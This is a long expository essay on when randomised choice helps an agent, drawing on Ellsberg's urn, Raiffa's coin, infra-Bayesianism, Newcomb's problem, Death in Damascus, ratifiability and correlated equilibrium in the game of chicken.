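Icard takes another example from Hellman and Cover. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses and keeps guessing whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely at the outset, and the agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic machine starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. Even the 99% coin lands tails eventually, so the machine's accuracy falls from 68% after 100 tosses to little better than chance after 500. The best randomising machine also switches to 90% at tails, but each time it sees heads while guessing 90%, it switches back with a probability of about 0.03. Its accuracy stays at about 77% after the first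 few dozen tosses.

This example answers the Bayesian objection. The proof assumes that a randomised policy is a mixture of pure policies the agent could follow, and that assumption fails here. After 500 tosses, every deterministic two-state machine performs at about chance, and so does any mixture of them. The randomising machine does better, so its behaviour can't be such a mixture.

Limited memory gives randomising an advantage over a fixed choice only if the agent, like the absent-minded driver, can return to the same memory state at times when it would help to act differently.

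A third example from Icard depends partly on worst-case reasoning. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different people ate there in a year, without keeping a list. With so little memory, no deterministic method can meet the worst-case standard of giving a good estimate for every possible sequence of customers, but a randomised method can. If the owner had probabilities for the sequences, and the method made all its random draws at the start, the averaging argument would apply again.

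### Ellsberg's urn and Raiffa's coin

Worst-case reasoning can make a coin toss valuable even in a single decision. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each containing 100 balls, each red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in the other. As EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* explains, the player chooses an urn, bets on a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this preference, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn.

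Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty without known probabilities. In a common model of ambiguity aversion, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of probability distributions and values each option by its expected utility under the worst of them. Suppose one dollar is one unit of utility and the unknown urn could have any composition. A bet on red is then worth 0, because there may be no red balls, and a bet on black is likewise worth 0.

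Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that the player can toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and black after tails. If the urn contains $r$ red balls, the expected payoff is ½ × $r$ + ½ × (100 − $r$) = 50 dollars, whatever $r$ is.

| Bet on the unknown urn | No red balls | 50 red balls | 100 red balls | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Black | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
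| Colour chosen by a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin thus makes the unknown urn as good as the known one. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version in which the known urn wins only 49% of the time, so the coin is strictly better. They also cite a general result that Kuzmics derived from a theorem by Abraham Wald. If a person can randomise and will stick to the result, choices that fit the usual models of ambiguity aversion also fit expected utility with some definite probabilities. The two-headed coin is an example, since the minimax rule there was also a Bayes rule.

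The guarantee depends on the order of two steps. Raiffa averages over the toss first and then looks for the worst urn:

$$\min_r \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\, r + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - r)\right] = 50.$$

If the urn's composition may depend on how the coin lands, the worst case has no red balls after heads and no black balls after tails:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \min_r\, r + \tfrac{1}{2} \min_r\, (100 - r) = 0.$$

The second formula also describes an agent that evaluates its bet only after the toss. The agent then has a bet on red if the coin landed heads or on black if it landed tails, and either bet is worth 0. This holds even if someone filled the urn long before the toss.

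Economists have modelled the coin toss both before and after the ambiguous event is settled. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that in the standard framework for choice under ambiguity, the event is implicitly settled before the coin lands, which favours Raiffa. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, model a person who dislikes a toss that comes first. In their example, she can bet $100 that the temperature will reach 20°C in Athens or that it will do so in Beijing, two cities she doesn't know well. If she tosses a coin to choose the city, the bet is still ambiguous, and she has to think about two cities instead of one.

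Tossing a coin can also remove some of the ambiguity but not all of it. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an agent who believes that nature has already chosen a set of possible probabilities and will choose one of them after she moves. Suppose the urn has either 20 to 40 red balls or 60 to 80, and the range is already fixed but the exact number may depend on the toss. A bet on one colour guarantees only $20. If the agent bets on red after heads and black after tails, and the range is 20 to 40, the worst cases are 20 red balls after heads, worth $20, and 60 black balls after tails, worth $60. These average $40. The other range gives the same average, so the coin raises the guaranteed amount from $20 to $40.

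According to *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), someone who offers a contract to an ambiguity-averse agent can exploit that aversion if and only if the agent must choose a pure action and so cannot randomise.

### Does the draw bind the agent?

Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the agent now re-evaluates its options, the bet on red is worth 0 and a new toss is worth 50, so it wants to toss again. The next toss will leave it in the same position. Kuzmics and colleagues note that such an agent could toss "again ad infinitum", and may end up choosing the known urn. If each new toss costs a dollar, the agent will keep paying and never get a bet it is content to keep.

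This is the charge of dynamic inconsistency, that the agent makes a plan and then no longer wants to carry it out, although it has learned nothing about the urn. *Ambiguous Contracts* mentions a formal condition from Bade (2023) that an agent should not change its beliefs in response to a signal independent of its environment, such as a coin toss. An agent that meets this condition considers the same urns possible after the toss as before, so the bet on red is still ambiguous. An expected utility maximiser avoids the problem because it tosses coins only between options it values equally.

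Someone else can also carry out the result for the agent. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, after participants watched explanations for and against the coin, 58% chose the known urn when they had to do any randomising themselves, compared with 23% when the experimenter offered to toss the coin and place the bet. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treated all their choices as a single problem when only one, selected at random, would count.

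In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents that depart from expected utility against the charge of dynamic inconsistency. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his reply that the charge assumes consequentialism, which here means that an agent should evaluate its remaining options only by what can still happen, as if the decision began afresh. Agents that strictly prefer a mixture already reject this way of separating one branch of a plan from the others, so requiring it after the coin toss assumes the principle in dispute.

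A common example is a parent who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The child who loses the toss asks for another. The parent can reply that this child has already had a fair chance. That reply depends on what could have happened, which she must ignore under consequentialism.

The same reply works for the urn. After heads, the agent can still take into account that it would have bet on black after tails. Keeping the bet on red makes the whole plan worth 50, as before. If the agent instead tosses again after heads, but would still have bet on black after tails, the plan is worth

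$$\min_r \left[\tfrac{1}{2} \times 50 + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - r)\right] = 25,$$

because the urn may contain only red balls. The agent therefore prefers to keep its bet.

The drawback is that an event that did not happen now affects the choice. Suppose two agents hold identical bets on red from the same urn, but one got its bet by tossing a coin and the other received it as a gift. The first will refuse a new toss, while the second will pay for one. Machina's reply also works only for agents that take into account the branch that did not occur. An agent that evaluates its options afresh after each toss is still inconsistent.

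The parent can also make her preference for the toss fit expected utility by treating "a treat after a fair draw" and "a treat without a draw" as different outcomes, because the draw then has value of its own. This doesn't help the player at the urn, who cares only about the money. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) draws a similar distinction between attitudes to uncertain prospects that are part of what the agent ultimately wants and attitudes that matter only because of the outcomes they may lead to. It argues that the dynamic-choice argument against such preferences fails in both cases.

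### Planning against an imagined adversary

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents in a world too complex for them to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that a hypothesis in this theory is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the worst-case distribution in the set.

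In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case. They write that Murphy looks at the agent's policy and then picks the environment, so Murphy chooses before any later draw. The draw may still not protect the agent, because an environment is a complete rule for how the world responds to events, and Murphy may be able to pick one that responds to the draw's result. The hypothesis determines whether such environments are available. In one model Kosoy describes, a coin sometimes reverses the agent's intended action, and the hypothesis requires a predictor to predict the intended action before it sees the coin.

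Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic policies, for two reasons. The technical reason is that they represent predictors with environments that give the agent an infinite reward if it contradicts a prediction. An agent with a private coin could contradict any definite prediction with some probability, which would make its expected reward infinite. The other reason is that a randomised policy requires a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither observe nor affect.

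An agent following a deterministic policy can still act on the output of a random number generator in its environment, but the generator may be biased, insecure or missing. In Ellsberg's urn problem, the policy "toss the coin and bet accordingly" guarantees $50 if every environment in the hypothesis has a fair coin that is independent of the urn. The same policy guarantees nothing if the hypothesis also includes environments where the urn never contains the colour the coin selects.

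A private coin would help in one of the text's own examples. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The best deterministic policy is to always say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. If the agent could say "heads" a quarter of the time after seeing heads, using a random draw that neither environment can respond to, it would get 0.625 in both.

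Diffractor and Vanessa use the example to show how an agent should update. Before the toss, planning to say "tails" after heads guaranteed an expected reward of 0.5, while planning to say "heads" guaranteed only 0.25. After heads, both answers look equally bad if the agent considers only what can still happen, because each earns 0 in one of the environments. The infra-Bayesian update therefore also counts what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" after tails contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, saying "tails" after heads still guarantees 0.5, and saying "heads" only 0.25.

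The player at the urn decided against tossing again by a calculation of the same form. An infra-Bayesian agent that trusts Raiffa's coin and treats it as part of its environment will keep its bet after the toss. Kosoy notes that if the agent updated each distribution separately, it could abandon a plan that hedged between branches.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first implementation, for simple problems in which the agent's situation stays the same from step to step. Unlike the founding text, they allow randomised policies. The program calculates the worst-case expected value of each policy on a list, selects the policy with the highest, and only then draws an action from it. The imagined adversary therefore knows the odds but not the result of the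 draw. At Ellsberg's urn, such an agent would value Raiffa's coin at $50. But the actual environment receives both the policy and the action, and the guarantee fails if the environment responds to the action in a way the agent's hypothesis excludes.

In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines, A and B. A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and B pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and an adversary may be choosing them. The agent always plays B, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Randomising cannot raise this guarantee, because both machines can be at their lowest probabilities at the same time. In the urn example, the worst case for red is the best case for black. Tossing a fair coin to choose a machine would guarantee an average of 0.55 if the agent knew that the two probabilities always added up to 1.1 and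 could not depend on how the coin landed.

Aryal and colleagues report their results as regret, which is how much less the agent earns than the best policy would have earned. Randomising would reduce worst-case regret even in their original test. Always playing B can lead to a regret of 0.3 per step, when A pays with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4. An agent that plays B with probability 5/8 and A with probability 3/8 has an expected regret of at most 0.19 per step, as long as the machines cannot respond to the draw. The program does not choose this policy because it maximises its worst-case reward instead of minimising its worst-case regret.

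The comparison in this test also favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because each of its Bayesian rivals is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have played B too.

Another of their tests shows how much regret worst-case planning can add. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays out more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median total regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent given the true percentage did equally well, but one given a figure of 1% had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent given the true percentage.

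## What does a predictor know about a randomising agent?

An agent with definite probabilities gains nothing from a random draw if the state of the world does not depend on how it chooses. That condition fails if someone predicts the agent's policy and arranges the world based on the prediction. Randomising may then help, hurt or make no difference, depending on whether the predictor can foresee the result of the draw, only its odds, or neither.

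### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor puts the million in the closed box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing. She knows that its predictions are usually right.

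Evidential decision theory values each option by the utility the agent should expect on learning that she has chosen it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

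Neither theory gives her a reason to toss a coin, but a complete description of the problem still has to specify what the predictor does if she tosses one.

### The result, the odds or neither

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails. To a predictor who knows the result of the toss, her mixed strategy is a pure policy, because the toss determines her choice. The predictor fills the opaque box after heads and leaves it empty after tails, so she wins $1,000,000 or $1,000 with equal probability. Her expected winnings are the average of the two pure policies' payoffs, so she would do better to one-box for certain.

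A predictor who knows only the probabilities of an agent's choices needs a further rule for filling the opaque box, because the original problem allows only two predictions, one-boxing and two-boxing, and "one-box with probability 1/2" is neither. The value of tossing a coin depends heavily on that rule.

| What the predictor knows | When it fills the box | Expected winnings with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
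| The result of the toss | After heads | $500,500 |
| Only the odds | With the probability that she one-boxes | $500,500 |
| Only the odds | If she is at least as likely to one-box as to two-box | $1,000,500 |
| Only the odds | Never, if she randomises | $500 |
| Neither | With a fixed probability $q$ | $1,000,000$q$ + $500 |

In the last row, the prediction is unrelated to her policy. Two-boxing for certain would earn her another $500, and both theories recommend it.

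Neal reports that Nozick, in an endnote, had the predictor leave the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. Without this rule, an agent could expect more from randomising than from one-boxing if the predictor rounded her odds to the nearest pure choice.

Neal also describes Scott Aaronson's alternative, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability $p$ that the agent gives to one-boxing. The agent's expected winnings are then $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$, so evidential theory recommends $p = 1$. Causal theory still disagrees, recommending $p = 0$ because it treats the chance of a full box as settled. If the agent uses a fair coin, the predictor may be right only half the time. A predictor could run one simulation of the agent, with its own independent toss, to follow this rule without calculating $p$.

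Neal considers Nozick's ban on randomising unmotivated, since people commonly randomise in games. He compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty if the agent uses logarithms while deliberating. But he accepts that an unpredictable draw changes the problem. Suppose half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that her box is full. Her final choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so even evidential theory would then recommend taking both boxes.

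An agent may also overestimate how unpredictable her draw is. In another of Neal's examples, she one-boxes if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the result until she does the sum, but a predictor who can simulate her thoughts might know it beforehand.

What a predictor can know also depends on when the agent randomises. A predictor may learn the result of a coin toss the agent has already made, but only the odds of one she has yet to make, even if the two policies are outcome-equivalent. Kuhn's theorem compares policies within a fixed game, so it doesn't cover an environment that changes depending on how the agent randomises.

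### The adversarial offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent ends up with less money than he might have had, but he doesn't lose any. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which he does lose money. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and she and the buyer both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

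Whichever box he buys contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so its expected value is $0.75 and he loses $0.25 on average. Evidential theory therefore recommends buying nothing.

A causal buyer reasons from what he believes about yesterday's prediction. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1 and B2, and $p_0$ his probability that she predicted no purchase. B1 contains money with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and B2 with probability $p_0 + p_1$. Together these come to

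$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1,$$

so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so causal theory recommends a purchase. Once he has made it, he realises that the box is probably empty and agrees with the seller's valuation.

The seller can also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, but after making her prediction, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal buyer will pay if he foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

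If the buyer chooses by tossing a coin and the seller can't foresee the result, the box he buys is full at least half the time and he gains at least $0.50 on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that causal theory never strictly prefers the toss, since its value is only the average of the values of the two boxes. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory just as faithfully, and he loses money. An extra cent in B1 might also be enough to break the tie.

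Some buyers cannot be unpredictable. A seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. People are also poor at randomising, and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by putting between $2 and $2.22 in the box instead of $3.

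She can also respond to the use of the coin. If she sees the buyer take it out and then empties both boxes, tossing it costs him about $1. He therefore won't toss it, and he is back with the original offer. Leaving the boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss may not work, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will also expect empty boxes and keep his money.

In this last version, tossing the coin causes the seller to punish the buyer, so tossing is a mistake under any theory. The version still shows that having a coin doesn't protect causal buyers in general. But if nobody can foresee the toss or punish it, a causal buyer who breaks ties with a coin makes a profit. The remaining disagreement is about whether a theory of rational choice may assume that such a coin is available.

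### When the seller runs a copy of the buyer

A seller could predict the buyer's choice by running a simulated copy of him. Suppose the buyer and the copy each toss a fair coin to choose between B1 and B2. If their tosses are independent, they choose different boxes half the time, so the buyer's box is full half the time and he gains $0.50 on average. If their tosses always match, they always choose the same box, so the buyer always gets an empty one and loses $1. His best option is then to buy nothing. The two cases differ only in how the tosses are correlated, since the odds of choosing each box are the same in both.

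With independent draws, he can do better still by sometimes declining to buy. If he buys each box with probability $p$, any given box is full with probability $1-p$, and his expected gain is

$$2p\,[3(1-p) - 1] = 4p - 6p^2.$$

This peaks at $p = 1/3$, where he gains about $0.67. He buys less often than with the coin, but the boxes are full more often because the copy also buys less often.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model environments of this kind in general, using a dependence function that takes the agent's policy as input and gives the policies of other parts of the world, such as predictors. They ask whether causal decision theory can recommend the policy that is best ex ante, before the agent is in the situation, if the agent thinks it might be a simulation. It can in Newcomb's problem. Suppose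 the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and costs $1,000 if it isn't, so the expected advantage of one-boxing is $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach makes the best ex ante policy acceptable to a causal agent whenever the dependence function is smooth enough. They assume that the agent and everything that depends on it draw independently once their policies are fixed, and they report that this assumption cannot be relaxed.

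The offer with a copy shows why. Suppose the buyer's policy is to choose B1, B2 or nothing with probability 1/3 each, and he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the copy. When the two draw independently, buying a box is worth $1 if he is the original and $0.33 if he is the copy, because the copy's purchase empties only one box. Declining is worth $0 if he is the original and $1.33 if he is the copy, because both boxes will then be full. Each option averages about $0.67, so he has no reason to abandon the policy.

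If the draws always match, the best policy is to decline every time, but a causal buyer will not follow it. If he is the original, the copy has declined, so both boxes are full and buying one gains him $2. If he is the copy, buying costs him nothing, because the original will decline anyway. He therefore wants to buy, even though he knows he may be the copy.

The approach can also fail if a small change in the agent's probabilities abruptly changes the environment's response. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any positive probability. The best policy is never to drink, but under that policy the wine is safe, so a causal agent wants to drink it.

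### Death in Damascus

In a story Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death the next day. Death has predicted whether the man will stay or go to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. If the man leans towards staying, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better. If he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better for the same reason.

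Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who sells a coin toss for a small fee. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Lu's dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, which defends causal theory, sets out Ahmed's argument. Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is $d$. On evidential theory, choosing either city himself is worth about 0 to the man and buying the toss is worth $5 - d$, so he should pay.

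Suppose the man believes with probability $q$ that Death is in Damascus. On causal theory, going to Aleppo is then worth $10q$ and staying is worth $10(1-q)$. These values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is greater than the toss's value of $5 - d$. So under causal theory the toss is never the best option, even if it costs only a penny. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay for the toss and concludes that causal theory is false.

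### Tossing a coin and being undecided

Defenders of causal theory reply that the man's beliefs should change as he deliberates. The more he leans towards one city, the less attractive that city becomes. His deliberation seems to settle only when he is exactly undecided and certain that he won't pay for the toss. Something other than deliberation then has to break the tie. The philosopher William Harper described such an agent as having "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Lu asks why anyone would pay a merchant for randomness available free.

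This reply compares two different things. A mixed act is an option the agent can choose, such as tossing a coin and acting on the result. Indecision is a state of mind in which the agent gives each action some probability but doesn't choose what finally breaks the tie. Both can give each city a probability of 1/2, but Death may be able to foresee the outcome of one and not the other.

Schwarz works through the possibilities in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. The table gives the average score he initially assigns to each kind of agent.

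| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | $5 - d$ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | $5 - d$ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two rows, and Schwarz counts these as cases against evidential theory. But in this comparison, only the causal agent can use indecision as a free way to randomise. An evidential agent who could remain undecided on purpose would also score 5.

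Ahmed's argument concerns the third row. Schwarz argues that causal theory doesn't recommend indecision there. If the man is undecided, he is certain to meet Death, so going straight to either city looks better. If he is certain that he will toss the coin, he believes that Death had to choose a city without knowing the result. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to offer the same even chance of avoiding Death without the fee. No decision or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that causal theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states, of which tossing the coin has the highest expected utility.

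Lu doubts that the third row is possible. Lu argues that Death might simulate the man's reasoning up to the point where he is undecided, but no further, because the last step looks random to the man. This doesn't follow, because something fixed, such as the sum of someone's phone digits, can also look random to them. A simulation that includes whatever breaks the tie will break it in the same way. The merchant's coin, however, may lie outside what Death has simulated.

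Lu also argues that the timing of the prediction matters. Suppose a penalty kicker faces a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots, and has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. Lu would use it against a goalkeeper who reads the kicker's muscles, but not against one who picks a side in advance and closes his eyes. Causal theory gives the same verdicts, since the kicker can't affect the second goalkeeper's choice. But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of deliberate shots, kickers who use the gadget will score far more often than those who don't. Readers who side with Ahmed about the coin will probably use the gadget in both cases.

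### Choices that still look best once made

A choice is ratifiable if it is still the best option, by causal theory, for an agent who knows that she is going to make it. For a policy $\pi$ that may randomise, write $V_\pi(a)$ for the causal expected utility of action $a$ in the environment that $\pi$ itself produces. The policy is ratifiable if

$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V_\pi(a) \ge V_\pi(b) \text{ for every action } b.$$

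Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but none of the three pure options is ratifiable in the adversarial offer. A buyer who knows that he will buy B1 would rather have B2, and vice versa. If he knows that he will buy nothing, he expects money in both boxes and wants to buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a fair toss between the boxes is ratifiable if the seller can't foresee or respond to it. If she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, no option is ratifiable.

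Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace proposed mixed decisions as a general remedy for such cases. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, shows that the remedy works only if the predictor can foresee the odds but not the result. In his main example, a game-show contestant can open one of two boxes, A or B, and gets a $10 bonus if she opens A. The host has already put $100 in the box he predicted she would not open.

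Suppose first that the host can foresee only the probability with which she opens A. He puts the money in B if that probability is above 11/20 and in A if it is below. At exactly 11/20, he puts the money in A with probability 9/20. If she opens A with probability 11/20, then A is worth 9/20 × $100 + $10 = $55 and B is worth 11/20 × $100 = $55. She has no reason to change her mind, so the mixed decision is ratifiable.

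Now suppose the host can foresee which box she will actually open. If she keeps the same odds, she can be certain she won't get the $100, so her decision is worth only the average bonus, 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. But she doesn't know which box she will open, so she still thinks the money is in A with probability 9/20, and opening either box outright seems to be worth $55. More generally, if she opens A with probability $p$, the mixed decision is worth $10p$ dollars, while opening A for certain seems to be worth $100(1-p) + 10$ dollars and opening B for certain $100p$ dollars. Both of these amounts are larger than $10p$ for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so no mixed decision is ratifiable.

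According to Plommer, Arntzenius was wrong to value a mixed decision as the average of the options it might select. That is correct only if the result of the draw is independent of where the money is. Plommer compares the mixed decision to a bet on two brothers from an animal shelter, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. On its own, a bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you will lose every time.

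Plommer thinks Death in Damascus must also involve a predictor who foresees the result of any randomising, because a man could otherwise use it to escape Death half the time. He concludes that rationality can't require a ratifiable choice, since there may not be one. In his view, it is permissible for the contestant to open either box. He leaves open how she could carry out a decision that will look wrong to her as soon as she makes it.

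### What a learner can settle on

Ratifiability also limits what programs can learn by trial and error. A value-based learner estimates the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly takes the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, because its estimates reflect the environment that its own policy produces. If it settled on a policy that still gave some probability to an inferior action, its estimates would eventually show this, and the policy would change again.

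A ratifiable policy may be far from the best one. Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the chance that the predictor fills the box each round equals the learner's current probability of one-boxing. Under any policy, two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average than one-boxing. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to two-box every time, which earns $1,000 a round, while always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000. In the offer with an independently randomising copy, the only ratifiable policy is the fair toss between B1 and B2, which gains $0.50. The best policy sometimes declines to buy and gains $0.67. It is not ratifiable, because under it each box is worth $1 more than its price, so a learner would stop declining.

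Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a different standard for learners. Their agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. It must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict more reward than the agent itself expects, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short. They apply this to a simplified adversarial offer, in which a safe option always pays 1/2 and a risky one pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew its own choice in advance could never choose optimally, because the other option would always pay more. The learning agent finds that it gets nothing whenever it takes the risky option, and comes to choose the safe one almost every time, without randomising. It also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

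Other theories of learning aim for low regret, measured here against what another choice would have earned. In the simplified offer, a deterministic agent always has high regret, but an agent whose draws are independent of how the environment sets the rewards can bring its average regret to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in this way in practice. To predict the draws, an adversary would need the program's code, the exact state of the machine and any random input from outside, such as a video stream. They still object to making independent randomisation part of the theory, because they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent may face. It also seems odd to them for a theory to depend on the fact that agents without independent randomness are currently rare.

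They also give a case in which minimising regret reduces the agent's reward. The agent takes action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and action 2 pays $p/4$ more than that. The expected reward and the regret are

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac{p(1-p)}{4} \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{p^2}{4}.$$

Both increase with $p$. An agent that minimises regret always takes action 2 and earns 1/4, while an agent that always takes action 1 earns 3/4. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist can reply that action 2 always gives at least as much reward as action 1 in the agent's actual situation. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about such cases, but they consider it undesirable for a standard to require the agent to minimise its own reward.

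## What changes when several agents share one draw?

How much a buyer should buy when he faces a copy of himself depends on whether their random draws are independent or always match. The same distinction matters whenever several agents randomise in one game.

A draw is private if one agent observes it and it is independent of everything the other agents observe. Aumann calls such an event "secret". A draw is shared if it affects what two or more agents observe before they act. They may observe different things, as when a referee draws a card and shows each player a different part of it. In the seed notation, player $j$'s action is $a_j = \pi_j(\omega_j, i_j)$. The seeds $\omega_1, \omega_2, \dots$ are independent when the randomness is private and correlated when it is shared. In the simplest shared case, they are all the same number.

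### A signal in the game of chicken

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and players who randomise do so privately. In 1974, Aumann showed that a shared signal can make every player better off than in any Nash equilibrium. A small example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on.

| | Second swerves | Second drives on |
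|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver always swerves and the other never does. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, independently of the other, so they crash one time in nine. Swerving then has an expected payoff of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 14/3, and driving on has an expected payoff of ⅔ × 7 = 14/3, so neither driver can gain by changing.

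Now suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only what that driver should do. If both obey, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Nobody enforces the advice, so each driver has to want to follow it:

- A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "swerve". Driving on is worth 7 and swerving 6.
- A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and driving on (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

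Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. In general, a distribution $p$ over the players' combined actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $j$, every recommended action $a_j$ and every alternative $b_j$,

$$\sum_{a_{-j}} p(a_j, a_{-j})\,\big[u_j(a_j, a_{-j}) - u_j(b_j, a_{-j})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $a_{-j}$ stands for the other players' actions.

The referee must not announce the whole result. If both drivers knew that both had heard "swerve", each would drive on to get 7 instead of 6. A fully public signal can only select among the Nash equilibria. In each of these, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 9 or 28/3, so the signal can't give both drivers more than 14/3.

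Aumann's own example has the same payoffs inside a larger game with three actions per player. A device produces A, B or C with equal probability. Instead of receiving advice, the first player learns only whether it was A, and the second only whether it was C. In chicken, the first driver could drive on only after A and the second only after C, so both would swerve after B.

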